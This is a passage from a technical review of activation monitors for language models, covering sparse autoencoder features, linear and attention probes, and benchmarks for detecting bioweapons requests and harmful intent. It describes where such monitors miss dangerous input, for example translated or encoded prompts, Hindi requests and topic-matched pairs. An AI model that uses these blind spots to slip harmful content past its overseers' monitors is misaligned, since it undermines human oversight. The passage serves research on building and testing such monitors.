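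For an alarm, shrinkage does less harm than absorption. If every activation is lower by 1, the operator can lower the threshold by 1 and flag the same texts, except those whose activation would have been below $\lambda/2$ and is now zero. In a real SAE the reduction won't be so uniform, because many features contribute to each reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues believe that shrinkage significantly harms SAE performance. They tried a different penalty that improved their metrics but made the features less interpretable, for reasons they don't know.

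Later designs avoid penalising size. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe-SAIL*, describe two of them: TopK SAEs, which fix the number of active features, and JumpReLU SAEs, which penalise a feature for being on at all, however strongly it fires. A JumpReLU feature with a raw score $z$ and a learned cutoff $\theta$ has the activation

$$f = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

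Strong activations keep their full size, but the SAE now has its own threshold, $\theta$. An operator who sets the detection threshold $t$ below $\theta$ catches no additional texts. If $\theta$ is 3, a dangerous text with a raw score of 2.5 gets an activation of zero, and the detector misses it.

Removing shrinkage doesn't remove absorption. When the general feature doesn't activate on anthrax, the number of active features falls from two to one, so a penalty on that number also favors absorption. In a TopK SAE, another feature that improves the reconstruction can take the freed place. Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in a toy version of the TopK design, and most of their results on real models come from JumpReLU SAEs.

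The simple encoder causes further errors in strength. Choi and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, where they knew the true directions and strengths. With about 3,000 true concepts, a standard ReLU SAE learned the directions almost perfectly (an average cosine similarity of 0.98), but its activations had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true strengths. When the researchers kept the directions fixed and found the best activations for each input by iterative optimisation, the correlation rose to 0.975, so most of the error came from the encoder calculating activations in a single step. With about 12,000 true concepts, the SAE didn't learn the directions well, and optimising the activations hardly helped.

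### Training on dangerous text

The frequency rule suggests that training the SAE on more text about a danger could add the missing features. If a topic makes up one token in a billion, showing the SAE a hundred times more of it would raise that to one in ten million, roughly the lowest frequency that the 12 million live features in Anthropic's largest SAE could cover. This assumes that the topic's frequency in the SAE's own training data determines whether it gets a feature. Its frequency in Claude's training data may matter too, and Templeton and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects because their SAEs and Claude had learned from very similar data.

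Some informal evidence supports the idea. A commenter under *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* reports training an SAE only on chess data, using a model that had received extra training on chess, and finding that all its features were about chess. The commenter recommends including many texts that show whatever one wants to detect. The post's author suggests a cleaner experiment, training SAEs on different mixtures of English and Arabic to see how much Arabic it takes for an Arabic feature to appear.

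To apply the idea to safety, Weng and colleagues at Alibaba and several universities trained SAEs on Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using questions and answers about politics, pornography, violence and terrorism. To find relevant features, they wrote pairs of nearly identical queries, only one of which contained a sensitive concept, and kept the features that responded to the difference. The project produced 1,758 safety-related features with written explanations. Its four domains did not include biological weapons.

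How many features they found depended heavily on how many the SAE could use at once. These are the results for five SAEs on the same part of the model, each with 20,480 features:

| Features active at once | Safety-related features found |
|---|---|
| 20 | 366 |
| 200 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0 |

The researchers' explanation is that safety topics occupy a small part of the model's activation space. As the SAE becomes less sparse, its features spread out to cover common concepts, and fewer are left for safety. A poor choice of sparsity could therefore leave an operator with no useful features, even with suitable training data. The comparison does not vary the training data, so it doesn't measure how much the safety texts helped.

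The specialised features still missed some cases. Weng and colleagues asked the model about the purpose of 20 pornographic websites and recorded how strongly three features that track adult content fired. These features barely fired on onlyfans.com, even though the model confidently classed the site as adult. The team suggests that the model may rely on other features there or may only weakly associate the site with explicit content. The first explanation fits the model's confidence better.

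In another case, the miss may have come from the language model itself. On an English request related to child sexual abuse, features for sexual exploitation fired and the model refused. On a malicious request in Hindi, the relevant features were weak or absent, and the model failed to give a safe response. The researchers conclude that the model didn't understand the concepts in Hindi. If so, a better SAE would not have helped, because the activations contained little to find. A lower threshold could catch weak features but not absent ones. Both findings come from small case studies, so they are better evidence that such misses occur than of how often they occur.

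### Finding the same features again

A feature that detects dangerous content in one SAE may have no equivalent in another, as Delisle and Tan found when they compared training runs. Choi and colleagues attribute part of this to the encoder. If it misestimates the activations during training, every update to the feature directions uses those wrong estimates, and different runs can learn different directions. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each input, it searches for the best set of activations under an L1 penalty, then recalculates the strengths of the chosen features without the penalty to undo the shrinkage it causes. It also discourages nearly identical directions for features that fire together.

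A new sparse autoencoder (SAE) design was tested on GPT-2, Pythia-160M and two image models. Each version was trained from three random starts, and the features were matched across runs. Matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and matched activations had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% better than the average of six existing SAE designs, but only 1.9% and 13.3% better than the best existing design on each measure.

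Undoing the shrinkage was essential on Pythia. With neither that step nor the rule against similar directions, 9,767 of about 12,300 features never fired. Adding the step left no dead features.

Greater consistency didn't produce better detectors. On the 113 classification tasks, the best single ConSDL feature had an average AUROC of 0.73 on Pythia and 0.74 on GPT-2, about the same as features from existing designs. The method may also increase splitting. A standard SAE on Pythia had one feature for baseball, while ConSDL had separate features for topics such as team names, pitching and field positions. An operator using ConSDL would find much the same features after retraining, but might need more of them to detect one type of dangerous content.

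The alarm would also need more computation, because ConSDL solves an optimisation problem over all the features at once. Choi and colleagues have tested it only on relatively small models, and they leave open whether the gains would extend to models with billions of parameters.

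## Classifiers built from many features

If each feature covers only part of a danger, a monitor can combine several. Suppose three hypothetical biological-weapons features each fire independently on 60% of dangerous prompts and 1% of harmless ones. An alarm that sounds when any of them fires catches 94% of the dangerous prompts ($1 - 0.4^3$) and flags about 3% of the harmless ones. An alarm that sounds only when two particular features both fire catches 36% and flags 0.01%. Real features aren't independent, and an operator rarely knows in advance which combinations matter, so researchers usually train a classifier on labelled examples to find them.

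The usual choice is logistic regression, which adds up the features with weights. Write $S_i$ for the pooled activation of feature $i$ on a text. Then

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = v_0 + v_1 S_1 + v_2 S_2 + \dots + v_m S_m$$

Training finds the weights $v_i$ that make the labels most probable, and the operator sets one threshold on the combined score. The weighted sum can compensate for splitting and absorption. For example, if a biological-weapons feature doesn't activate on anthrax because a separate anthrax feature activates instead, both can get positive weights, and either one raises the score. The classifier still can't detect a danger for which the SAE has no relevant features.

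With a million features and only a few thousand labelled prompts, the regression would fit chance patterns in the training set. Researchers therefore add an L1 penalty, $\mu(|v_1| + \dots + |v_m|)$, which sets most weights to exactly zero. The common choice for raw activations is an L2 penalty, on the squares of the weights, which shrinks them but rarely makes any of them zero. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* uses a blend that is mostly L1, after dividing each feature by its typical size so that the penalty doesn't favour features with large activations. Other researchers first pick the $k$ features whose average activation differs most between harmful and harmless examples, and fit weights only for those.

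A decision tree compares one feature with a threshold, and the result determines which feature it checks next. A tree can express "both A and B" exactly, and a person can follow its path for any prompt.

Thresholding one feature gives a linear classifier, so the best linear probe does at least as well on any labelled dataset. That argument doesn't apply to a sum of many features. Each feature's ReLU outputs zero on one side of its boundary, so the slope of the sum changes at every feature's boundary, and the sum can separate texts that no single hyperplane could. But the sum can use only the information the SAE preserved, whereas a probe can use the whole activation. Experiments are needed to show which effect is larger.

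A trained classifier needs labelled examples, whereas a prompt or two is usually enough to find a single feature, which is partly why Templeton and colleagues liked features. The number of labels may be modest. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title after covering linear, attention and SAE probes. A classifier is also harder to interpret. A reviewer can still split a score into the contributions $v_i S_i$ and see which features raised it, but each weight depends on all the others. If two features nearly always fire together, an L1 penalty may give one of them all the weight and the other none, so a weight of zero doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant.

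### Anthropic's bioweapons experiment

In October 2024 notes that they present as preliminary, Bricken and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They used an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and took features and activations from the middle layer of each model. The SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million features. They trained one classifier on features with an L1 penalty and another on raw activations with an L2 penalty.

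The researchers trained both classifiers on synthetic prompts, then tested them on several synthetic sets and one set of human-written prompts. The first synthetic set came from the same distribution as the training data, and the researchers used its held-out part to choose the strength of the penalties. The third set was the second translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into encodings such as base64. The first set was missing for Claude 3 Sonnet, so the researchers used the second to choose the penalties. The Sonnet result on the second set therefore isn't a fully independent test.

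Pooling made a large difference. When the classifier used each feature's maximum over the prompt, features outperformed raw activations on every synthetic set, though the lead was slight at best in the smaller model. On the human-written prompts, using only the last token worked better than taking the maximum, and raw activations slightly outperformed features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The team isn't sure why. Taking the maximum gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, which makes it easier to fit quirks of the synthetic data.

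Adding biology text to the SAE's training data improved the feature classifier on every set except the human-written one. Consistent formatting also helped. If the language model was trained on conversations with markers for each speaker, the texts used for the SAE and for the classifier needed the same markers.

Features had their best result on the translated and encoded prompts. With an SAE trained on a mix that was 90% biology, the feature classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. This means it ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one 4% of the time, versus 10% for raw activations. The gap was smaller on the same prompts before translation. In one example, a student asked about the after-effects of pneumonia in ordinary English and again in text-message shorthand. The raw-activation classifier labeled the two versions differently, while the feature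 classifier labeled both harmless.

This counts in favour of features, since people who want forbidden help may well switch language or encoding. But the human-written set is the closest of the six to the text a monitor would process in use, and neither features nor the extra biology text helped on it. Bricken and colleagues call raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable when accuracy matters most.

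### What the bioweapons classifiers relied on

The weights of the feature classifier revealed a problem with the data. One feature often had a large negative weight, so the classifier treated it as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless. But the feature tracked a formatting cue unrelated to biology. It was active on 10% to 15% of the prompts in the first three synthetic sets, and most of those prompts were harmless. The cue could mislead both the feature classifier and the raw-activation classifier.

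When Bricken and colleagues removed the feature and retrained, performance fell on those three synthetic sets and stayed about the same on the human-written prompts. Some of the accuracy on synthetic data therefore came from how that data was produced. Reading the weights exposed this, so features are useful for finding such problems even if the operator then deploys an ordinary probe.

The team also trained decision trees, which worked best at a depth of five levels. The trees did worse than logistic regression, although trees trained on features did better than trees trained on raw activations. To show how readable the trees are, the researchers printed a simplified one with two levels and three features. One feature fires on mentions of contagious or dangerous pathogens, another on turning something into an aerosol, and the third on keeping a pathogen viable.

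All the thresholds in this simplified tree were close to zero, so its output depended almost entirely on whether each feature fired, not on how strongly. With a threshold that low, a single-feature alarm would go off at every weak and doubtful activation. The tree can use low thresholds because it also checks a second feature. An article on vaccines may activate the pathogen feature weakly, but it is less likely to activate the aerosol feature as well. The shape of $p(a)$, which is important for a single-feature alarm, therefore hardly matters for a tree like this.

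The last experiment used the residual, which is the part of the model's activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The researchers trained a classifier on the residual alone and added its predicted probability to the feature classifier's inputs. This closed the gap in the cases where the feature classifier had done worse than a classifier trained on raw activations. More surprisingly, the classifier trained on the residual alone did about as well as those trained on features or raw activations.

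If the features had captured everything relevant, the residual should have been useless. The team didn't look into it further, but suggests shrinkage as a cause. If shrinkage lowers each active feature by $\lambda/2$, and the features' directions are perpendicular and of length 1, the residual becomes

$$\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \frac{\lambda}{2} \left( \mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_2 + \dots \right)$$

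with one term for each active feature. All the terms have the same size, so the residual would be a faint record of which features fired, and the near-zero thresholds of the tree suggest that such a record is enough. The less comfortable explanation is that the residual contains information about biological weapons that no feature had learned. The experiment can't tell the two apart.

### A test on 113 datasets

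In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, which are a broader basis for general claims than one synthetic dataset. Some tasks are easy, such as deciding whether a place is in Manhattan, and others are hard, such as deciding whether one sentence logically follows from another or whether a headline made the front page. They did most of the work on Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope SAEs and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes and fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression to them, using only their activations at the last token.

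The researchers tested whether these classifiers would help a practitioner who already had five ordinary methods for reading raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For each task, the simulated practitioner picks the method that scores best on validation data, then measures it on separate test data. The researchers ran this procedure with and without SAE classifiers among the options. Choosing the method on validation data avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs, reporting the one that happens to do best on the test data, and concluding that SAEs are better.

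With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected little benefit with so much data. So they made the tasks harder in four ways:

| Condition | What changed |
|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples |
| Class imbalance | Between 5% and 95% positive examples |
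| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped at random |
| Shifted inputs | 8 test sets that differ from the training data, for example in language |

SAE classifiers gave no consistent gain in any of them. For label noise and shifted inputs, where the validation data no longer resemble the test data, the researchers compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression on raw activations, and the SAE classifier generally did worse. (The most extreme imbalance, one positive in 20, is still far from the base rates that a monitor for weapons would face.)

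In one task, the classifier had to detect the phrase "living room", and the shifted test set was in French. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. They also had OpenAI's model o1 rank each task's top eight features by relevance, so that they could drop any that tracked coincidental patterns in the training data. This helped in two of three tasks, but only by 0.02 to 0.05, far less than the loss caused by the shift, so most of that loss came from relevant features that failed to fire.

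This differs from the bioweapons result, where features had the advantage on translated text. The two results don't directly conflict, because the tests differed in their SAEs, the amount of relevant text the SAEs were trained on, the pooling, and the concept. A feature for a two-word English phrase probably responds less to French than a feature for dangerous pathogens does. An operator would therefore have to test the features in every language that users write in.

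A single feature rarely did best, but it did on some mislabelled data. About 25% of the labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were wrong, judging by a majority vote of three large language models. On the mislabelled sentences, a single feature for ungrammatical text was more accurate than a classifier on 128 features, which was much more accurate than an ordinary probe. On the relabelled data as a whole, the methods were about equally accurate. The probe had presumably learned the dataset's mistakes, which the feature's direction had never been fitted to. Randomly flipped labels tend to average out in training, which may be why the label-noise condition showed no such advantage.

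Kantamneni and colleagues also checked the claim that features are particularly good at exposing irrelevant cues, and found many cues this way. A feature that fired mostly on punctuation could separate human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82, because the machine-written texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop. Another, labelled as a feature for mathematical or programming notation, scored about 0.99 on three news-topic classification tasks, apparently by tracking the length of the text. But when they ran the ordinary probe for the ChatGPT task over a large body of text, the highest-scoring tokens were also mostly punctuation. Features are still more convenient in practice because public websites already publish labels and examples for them.

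### Whether the gain comes from features or from pooling

The main tests on the 113 datasets used a single token, while the bioweapons classifiers did best with each feature's maximum over the prompt. To check whether this explained the difference in results, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison with max-pooled features on 60 of their datasets. Features then won more often, but a probe given the same tokens would too.

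Taking the maximum of each number across tokens can erase the signal that a probe on raw activations needs. Suppose a probe subtracts the second number in an activation from the first. A token with activation $(3, -3)$ scores 6, and one with $(-3, 3)$ scores $-6$, but the maximum of each number over the two tokens gives $(3, 3)$, which scores 0. Single numbers in an activation usually mean nothing by themselves, so their maxima mix unrelated things. A feature is more likely to represent one concept, and its maximum shows how strongly that concept appeared anywhere in the text.

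The researchers therefore built an attention probe, which learns two directions, $\mathbf{q}$ and $\mathbf{v}$. The first decides how much each token counts and the second gives the score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_j \alpha_j\, (\mathbf{x}_j \cdot \mathbf{v}), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_j \cdot \mathbf{q}}}{\sum_k e^{\mathbf{x}_k \cdot \mathbf{q}}}$$

The share of datasets on which the SAE classifier beat the baselines depended heavily on this choice:

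| SAE classifier | Baselines | SAE wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two on validation data | Last token or attention probe | 8.7% |

More than half of the features' apparent advantage disappeared once the baseline also used every token. The bioweapons study had compared features only with raw activations at the last token or with their maximum across tokens, so the features' lead on synthetic prompts may partly reflect a weak baseline. Bricken and colleagues had themselves suggested trying attention-based pooling next, and expected that it could help both kinds of classifier. Nobody outside Anthropic can test whether it would remove the lead, because the bioweapons prompts aren't public.

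Work at OpenAI has the same gap. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) tested a version of GPT-4o on four tasks: detecting harassment, detecting violence, detecting false answers to factual questions, and telling positive from negative film reviews. For harassment and violence, experts had labelled 2,610 passages by hand. The SAE had about 512,000 features and, unlike Anthropic's, no extra training on text related to the tasks. It was trained with a TopK rule, which the researchers then replaced with a fixed cutoff so that they could compute each feature separately.

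Given enough labelled examples, a classifier on the maxima of about 1,000 features beat a probe on the raw activation at the last token. The exact number of features made little difference, and even ten were competitive for harassment with the most training data. Taking maxima of raw activations made probes worse, as it did in the study of 113 datasets. The exception was film reviews, where taking the maximum hurt the SAE classifier when labels were few, probably because the model combines information about the review at the final token and the other tokens add noise.

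Tillman and Mossing also took maxima of the raw scores, before the cutoff sets most of them to zero, and found no substantial difference. The cutoff seems to do little harm when a classifier has a thousand features, although it greatly limits an alarm based on a single feature.

Results were mixed when the test text differed from the training text. For both harassment and violence, the researchers trained classifiers on English and tested them on other languages, and trained them on one conversation format and tested them on the other. In two of these four cases, SAE classifiers did worse on unfamiliar text than last-token probes with the same accuracy on familiar text. The SAE classifiers had more trouble with the change of language than with the change of format. This is again the opposite of what the bioweapons experiment found for translation.

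A simpler method did at least as well. The researchers added a question to the end of each passage, such as whether the text contains violence, and trained an ordinary probe on the question's last token. This takes some extra computation for every text, but it worked best when labels were scarce and generalized better to new kinds of text. Combining it with SAE features added almost nothing. The paper also reports, as an anecdote, that a much smaller model trained specifically for moderation matched or slightly beat the best of these methods.

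### Harmful intent

The test closest to a general safety alarm comes from Google DeepMind. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published notes on detecting whether a user wants to do harm, even when a jailbreak disguises the request. They trained classifiers on Gemma 2 9B's activations, using about 4,000 prompts. The harmful prompts came from a public benchmark and the harmless ones from a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and made others harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the harmful text contains.

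Another 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and innocent rewordings that were absent from training. The team expected features to do well on these prompts because a classifier with only a few meaningful inputs should have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns than a probe that can use thousands of numbers.

A linear probe instead generalized better than the feature classifiers, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones. The best single feature couldn't fit the training set. Classifiers using five or more features came close to the probe. With about 20 features, they fitted the training data and were nearly perfect on similar prompts, but they did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed about half of the gap. Adding the probes' training prompts to that SAE training made no significant difference,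 whereas extra biology text had helped in Anthropic's work.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Such a probe amounts to a weighted sum over all the features at once, because

$$\mathbf{u} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{c} + f_1\,(\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{d}_1) + \dots + f_F\,(\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{d}_F)$$

For the original Gemma Scope SAE, these probes lost 0.002 AUROC on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on the new ones. The loss shows that the SAE had discarded information that matters for unfamiliar prompts, so choosing too few features can't be the whole problem. Shrinkage from an L1 penalty can't explain the information left in the residual here, because Gemma Scope SAEs have no such penalty.

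Smith and colleagues suspect that the gap has several causes. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. The SAE may lack some of the relevant directions or have learned them badly. It may also have clean features for accidental patterns, which a sparse classifier could pick up as easily as the real signal. They are now unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

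The comparison is slightly biased against SAEs, since their features had helped the team clean the data. One of the best early features responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Without that discovery, the linear probe would presumably have learned the same false cue and done worse on new prompts. Partly because of these results, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

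### Using only whether a feature fired

The simplified bioweapons tree ignored activation strength because its thresholds happened to be near zero. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) ignored it deliberately in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They summed each feature's activation over all tokens and converted the total to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise. They then fitted a logistic regression to all of these binary values, using SAEs with 16,000 to 131,000 features. The tasks included detecting jailbreaks, unsafe instructions and toxic text in five languages, and the models were the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

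Rounding feature activations to 0 or 1 could help a classifier detect combinations of features. Suppose a classifier should flag text only when features for pathogens and aerosols both fire, and it gives each a weight of 1 and uses a threshold of 1.5. If activations are rounded, text must activate both features to reach the threshold. Without rounding, a textbook chapter that activates the pathogen feature at 3 would be flagged even if the aerosol feature is inactive. Sums over tokens also grow with text length, and rounding removes most of that effect.

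Gallifant and colleagues conclude that on-off features beat both word counts and raw activations at the last token. Their detailed figures for toxic text are closer than that suggests. These are the F1 scores, averaged over the two classes, for the larger base model on texts in their original languages:

| Layer | All features, on-off | Ten selected features | Raw activations, last token |
|---|---|---|---|
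| 9 | 0.759 | 0.72 | 0.772 |
| 20 | 0.794 | 0.76 | 0.792 |
| 31 | 0.766 | 0.79 | 0.765 |

The full set of features and the raw activations scored about the same, and at the last of these layers ten selected features scored higher than either. Using 50 selected features instead of ten gave the same score to two decimal places. In another comparison, which varied the amount of training data, however, the full set scored 0.85 to 0.90 and raw activations scored 0.80 to 0.85. Classifiers trained on English lost 15% to 20% of their F1 score in other languages.

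When Kantamneni and colleagues applied the same cutoff of 1 to their own max-pooled features, the classifiers got worse. They used 128 selected features instead of the full set, and took each feature's maximum instead of its sum. A maximum depends much less on text length than a sum does, so converting the values to on or off corrected less and mainly discarded information. On-off values can be good enough, but there is little evidence that activation strength is useless.

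Delisle and Tan choose the 1, 20 or 100 features most informative about the label, judging only by whether each feature fires, and then fit weights to the actual activations. They also include 20 randomly chosen active features as a control. This is a useful check because a classifier that does well on random features does not depend on the labels given to those features.

### Why the conclusions differ

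The five main studies used the word "features" for quite different classifiers:

| Study | Features in the classifier | Pooling of features | Ordinary probe | Outcome for features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | All, thinned by an L1 penalty | Maximum or last token | Maximum or last token | Ahead on synthetic prompts, slightly behind on human-written ones |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 16 or 128, sometimes one | Last token or maximum | Last token or attention | No consistent gain |
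| Smith and colleagues | One, 2 to 50, or all through the reconstruction | Maximum or fixed position | Linear probe | Behind, most clearly on new prompts |
| Tillman and Mossing | About 1,000, in one case ten | Maximum or last token | Mainly last token | Ahead with enough labels, mixed on new kinds of text |
| Gallifant and colleagues | All as on-off values, or 10 to 50 | Sum | Last token | Ahead or tied |

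None of the studies with a positive result compared features with an attention probe. That is probably the most important difference, but *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against attributing all of the difference in results to pooling. Gallifant and colleagues also chose features differently from Kantamneni and colleagues and used different classifiers, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time. DeepMind's notes suggest that the task matters too. Taking the maximum helped only a little on DeepMind's task, perhaps because the model had already gathered the evidence of harmful intent at the end of the user's message.

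Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, argues that earlier evaluations may have underestimated SAEs because they mostly used clean labels and little distribution shift. The argument appears on a page about Goodfire's own SAE probes for personal data. It applies to much of the literature, but less to the negative results above. Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately tested noisy labels and shifted inputs, DeepMind tested new jailbreaks, and features did no better in either study.

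Inputs that differ from the training data are hard for both SAE-based classifiers and ordinary probes. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained detectors of malicious prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, some on raw activations and some on an SAE with 131,072 features, and found that the SAE features were also susceptible to shortcuts in the datasets. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), ordinary probes for harmful requests ranked prompts about as well on later versions of a model as on the one they were trained on. But a threshold chosen on one dataset didn't carry over to another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

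## Whether the alarm detects a topic, an intention or the model's own conduct

Measuring a feature's sensitivity requires deciding which texts contain the concept. This is easy for Arabic script, but for a "biological weapons" feature the decision depends on what the operator means by danger, which could be a dangerous subject, a user's harmful aim, the model's plan to refuse, or harmful conduct by the model.

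### Four targets for one alarm

A biosecurity lecture, a request for help with making a weapon, a refusal and a compliant answer all concern the same subject, but they differ on everything else:

| Text the monitor reads | Dangerous subject | User's harmful aim | Plan to refuse | Harmful conduct by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity lecture | Yes | No | No | No |
| Request for weapon-making help | Yes | Yes | In some models | Not yet |
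| The same request and a refusal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same request and a compliant answer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose a log contains 100 exchanges about biological weapons: 60 lectures and other harmless texts, 30 requests for help that the model refused, and 10 that it answered. A hypothetical feature fires on 54 of the harmless texts, 27 of the refused requests and 3 of the answered ones.

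| Target | Cases | Flagged | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous subject | 100 | 84 | 84% | 100% |
| User's harmful aim | 40 | 30 | 75% | 36% |
| Plan to refuse | 30 | 27 | 90% | 32% |
| Harmful conduct by the model | 10 | 3 | 30% | 4% |

The feature fires on the same 84 exchanges in every row, but its sensitivity ranges from 30% to 90% depending on the target, and is undefined until the operator picks one. The 90% figure is the least useful of the four because the model had already declined those requests.

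A feature's label isn't enough to determine whether the feature detects a topic, an intention or the model's own conduct. The texts behind the label may share a subject, an aim and a tone, but a short label covers only one of these. Templeton and colleagues raised a version of this problem when they distinguished knowing about lies from lying.

### The same subject with a different aim

To find out whether a monitor responds to the aim or only to the subject, a researcher can hold the subject fixed. Dominik Schwarz did this in *The Entanglement Wall*, using pairs of requests on one topic and in similar phrasing, of which only one asks for something harmful. He writes the correct verdict $H$ as a function of three things:

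$$H = h(T, I, C)$$

A security analyst and a criminal can ask about a piece of malware in the same words. A monitor that reads only the request gives both the same score, so on such cases its sensitivity equals its false-alarm rate at every threshold. Schwarz therefore tests only the aim that a request expresses. An operator who needs to know the user's actual intent has to check the context, such as the user's role and whether anyone has authorised the work.

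For each of five open models, he averaged the activations on 100 harmful requests and on 100 ordinary ones, and used the difference as the monitor's direction. He set the threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 harmful requests and changed nothing after that. The broad test below used 320 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound harmful.

| Test | AUROC | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
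|---|---|---|---|
| Broad test | 0.996–0.999 | 94–98% | 0–1% |
| 70 matched pairs | 0.70–0.86 | 94–100% | 69–99% |

On the pairs, the monitors detected dangerous subjects very well, but at these thresholds the worst of them were nearly useless for detecting harmful aims. The broad test did not reveal this weakness, even though its harmless prompts were meant to be difficult.

A better threshold helped only partly. When Schwarz chose it on some of the matched pairs and tested it on the others, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was still 23% to 33%, where guessing gives 50%. Other classifiers trained on the same broad data missed many harmful requests instead, catching only 20% to 67% of those in the pairs while flagging at most 21% of the harmless ones.

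The activations did contain information that distinguishes the members of a pair. For three of the models, classifiers trained directly on matched pairs reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on held-out pairs and 0.93 to 0.98 on two further collections. The broad training data were therefore at least partly the problem, because they let a classifier succeed by recognising topics. But these results don't show that the models represent a user's intention in a form that an alarm could use. A classifier that only counts words reached about 0.95 after the same kind of training, so much of the difference within pairs can be detected from their wording.

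The pairs are also synthetic, and Schwarz assigned the labels himself. A language model that later labeled each request without seeing his labels matched 94% of them, but it rated only 72% of the pairs as similarly phrased. The study used no SAE features, which might fail less badly or more badly.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports a more positive result, a linear direction for harmful intent in 12 models, including some altered to no longer refuse. A hundred labelled examples of each class were enough to fit the direction, and it also worked on three harm benchmarks outside the training data.

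However, at the same layer, the direction fitted to the last token was nearly perpendicular to the one fitted to the maximum over all tokens, and removing the first left the second almost intact. At least two unrelated directions can therefore separate harmful benchmarks from harmless ones, so an operator can't assume that either is the model's representation of intent. Both directions could score well on a benchmark whose harmful and harmless prompts differ in subject.

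A probe meant to detect harmful intent can respond instead to other cues, such as alarming vocabulary. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives examples of harmless exchanges, including a discussion of strategy in a game, that most of its probes flagged because of individual words. Combining features could help. For instance, the simplified decision tree in Anthropic's bioweapons experiment required an aerosol as well as a pathogen, though a lecture can mention both.

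An operator might instead try to specify what the alarm detects by adding a question to the end of the text, as Tillman and Mossing did with their probes. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) finds that asking a model to classify its input makes malicious and harmless inputs easier to separate across datasets. But the benefit was largely the same whichever criterion the question used, and it appeared even when the labels were meaningless. So if asking about intent improves a probe, the operator still can't conclude that the probe detects intent.

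### A judgment of the request or a plan to refuse

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so harm and refusal usually occur together, and a monitor can score well by detecting either. The difference matters when the model is about to answer a harmful request, because a monitor that detects harm in the request would still flag it, while one that detects the model's plan to refuse would miss it.

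Mishra and colleagues tried to separate the two in their October 2026 study of 15 open models. They tested 38 ways of reading activations, which were linear probes, small neural networks and directions based on the average difference between two sets of prompts. None was an SAE feature. They took each reading at one of two points, the last token of the user's request or the last of the fixed markers before the reply, and describe the score for model $m$ on prompt $x$ as a mixture:

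$$s_m(x) = a_m J_m(x) + b_m P_m(x) + \varepsilon$$

$J_m$ is a judgment of the request, $P_m$ is the model's inclination to refuse it, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. The weights $a_m$ and $b_m$ can't be measured directly, because $J_m$ and $P_m$ depend on many of the same properties of the request. The researchers therefore used prompts on which models disagree. For models $A$ and $B$, they took the prompts that exactly one of the two refused. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which $A$'s score ranks the prompts that $A$ refused above those that $B$ refused, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same with the roles swapped. Then

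$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

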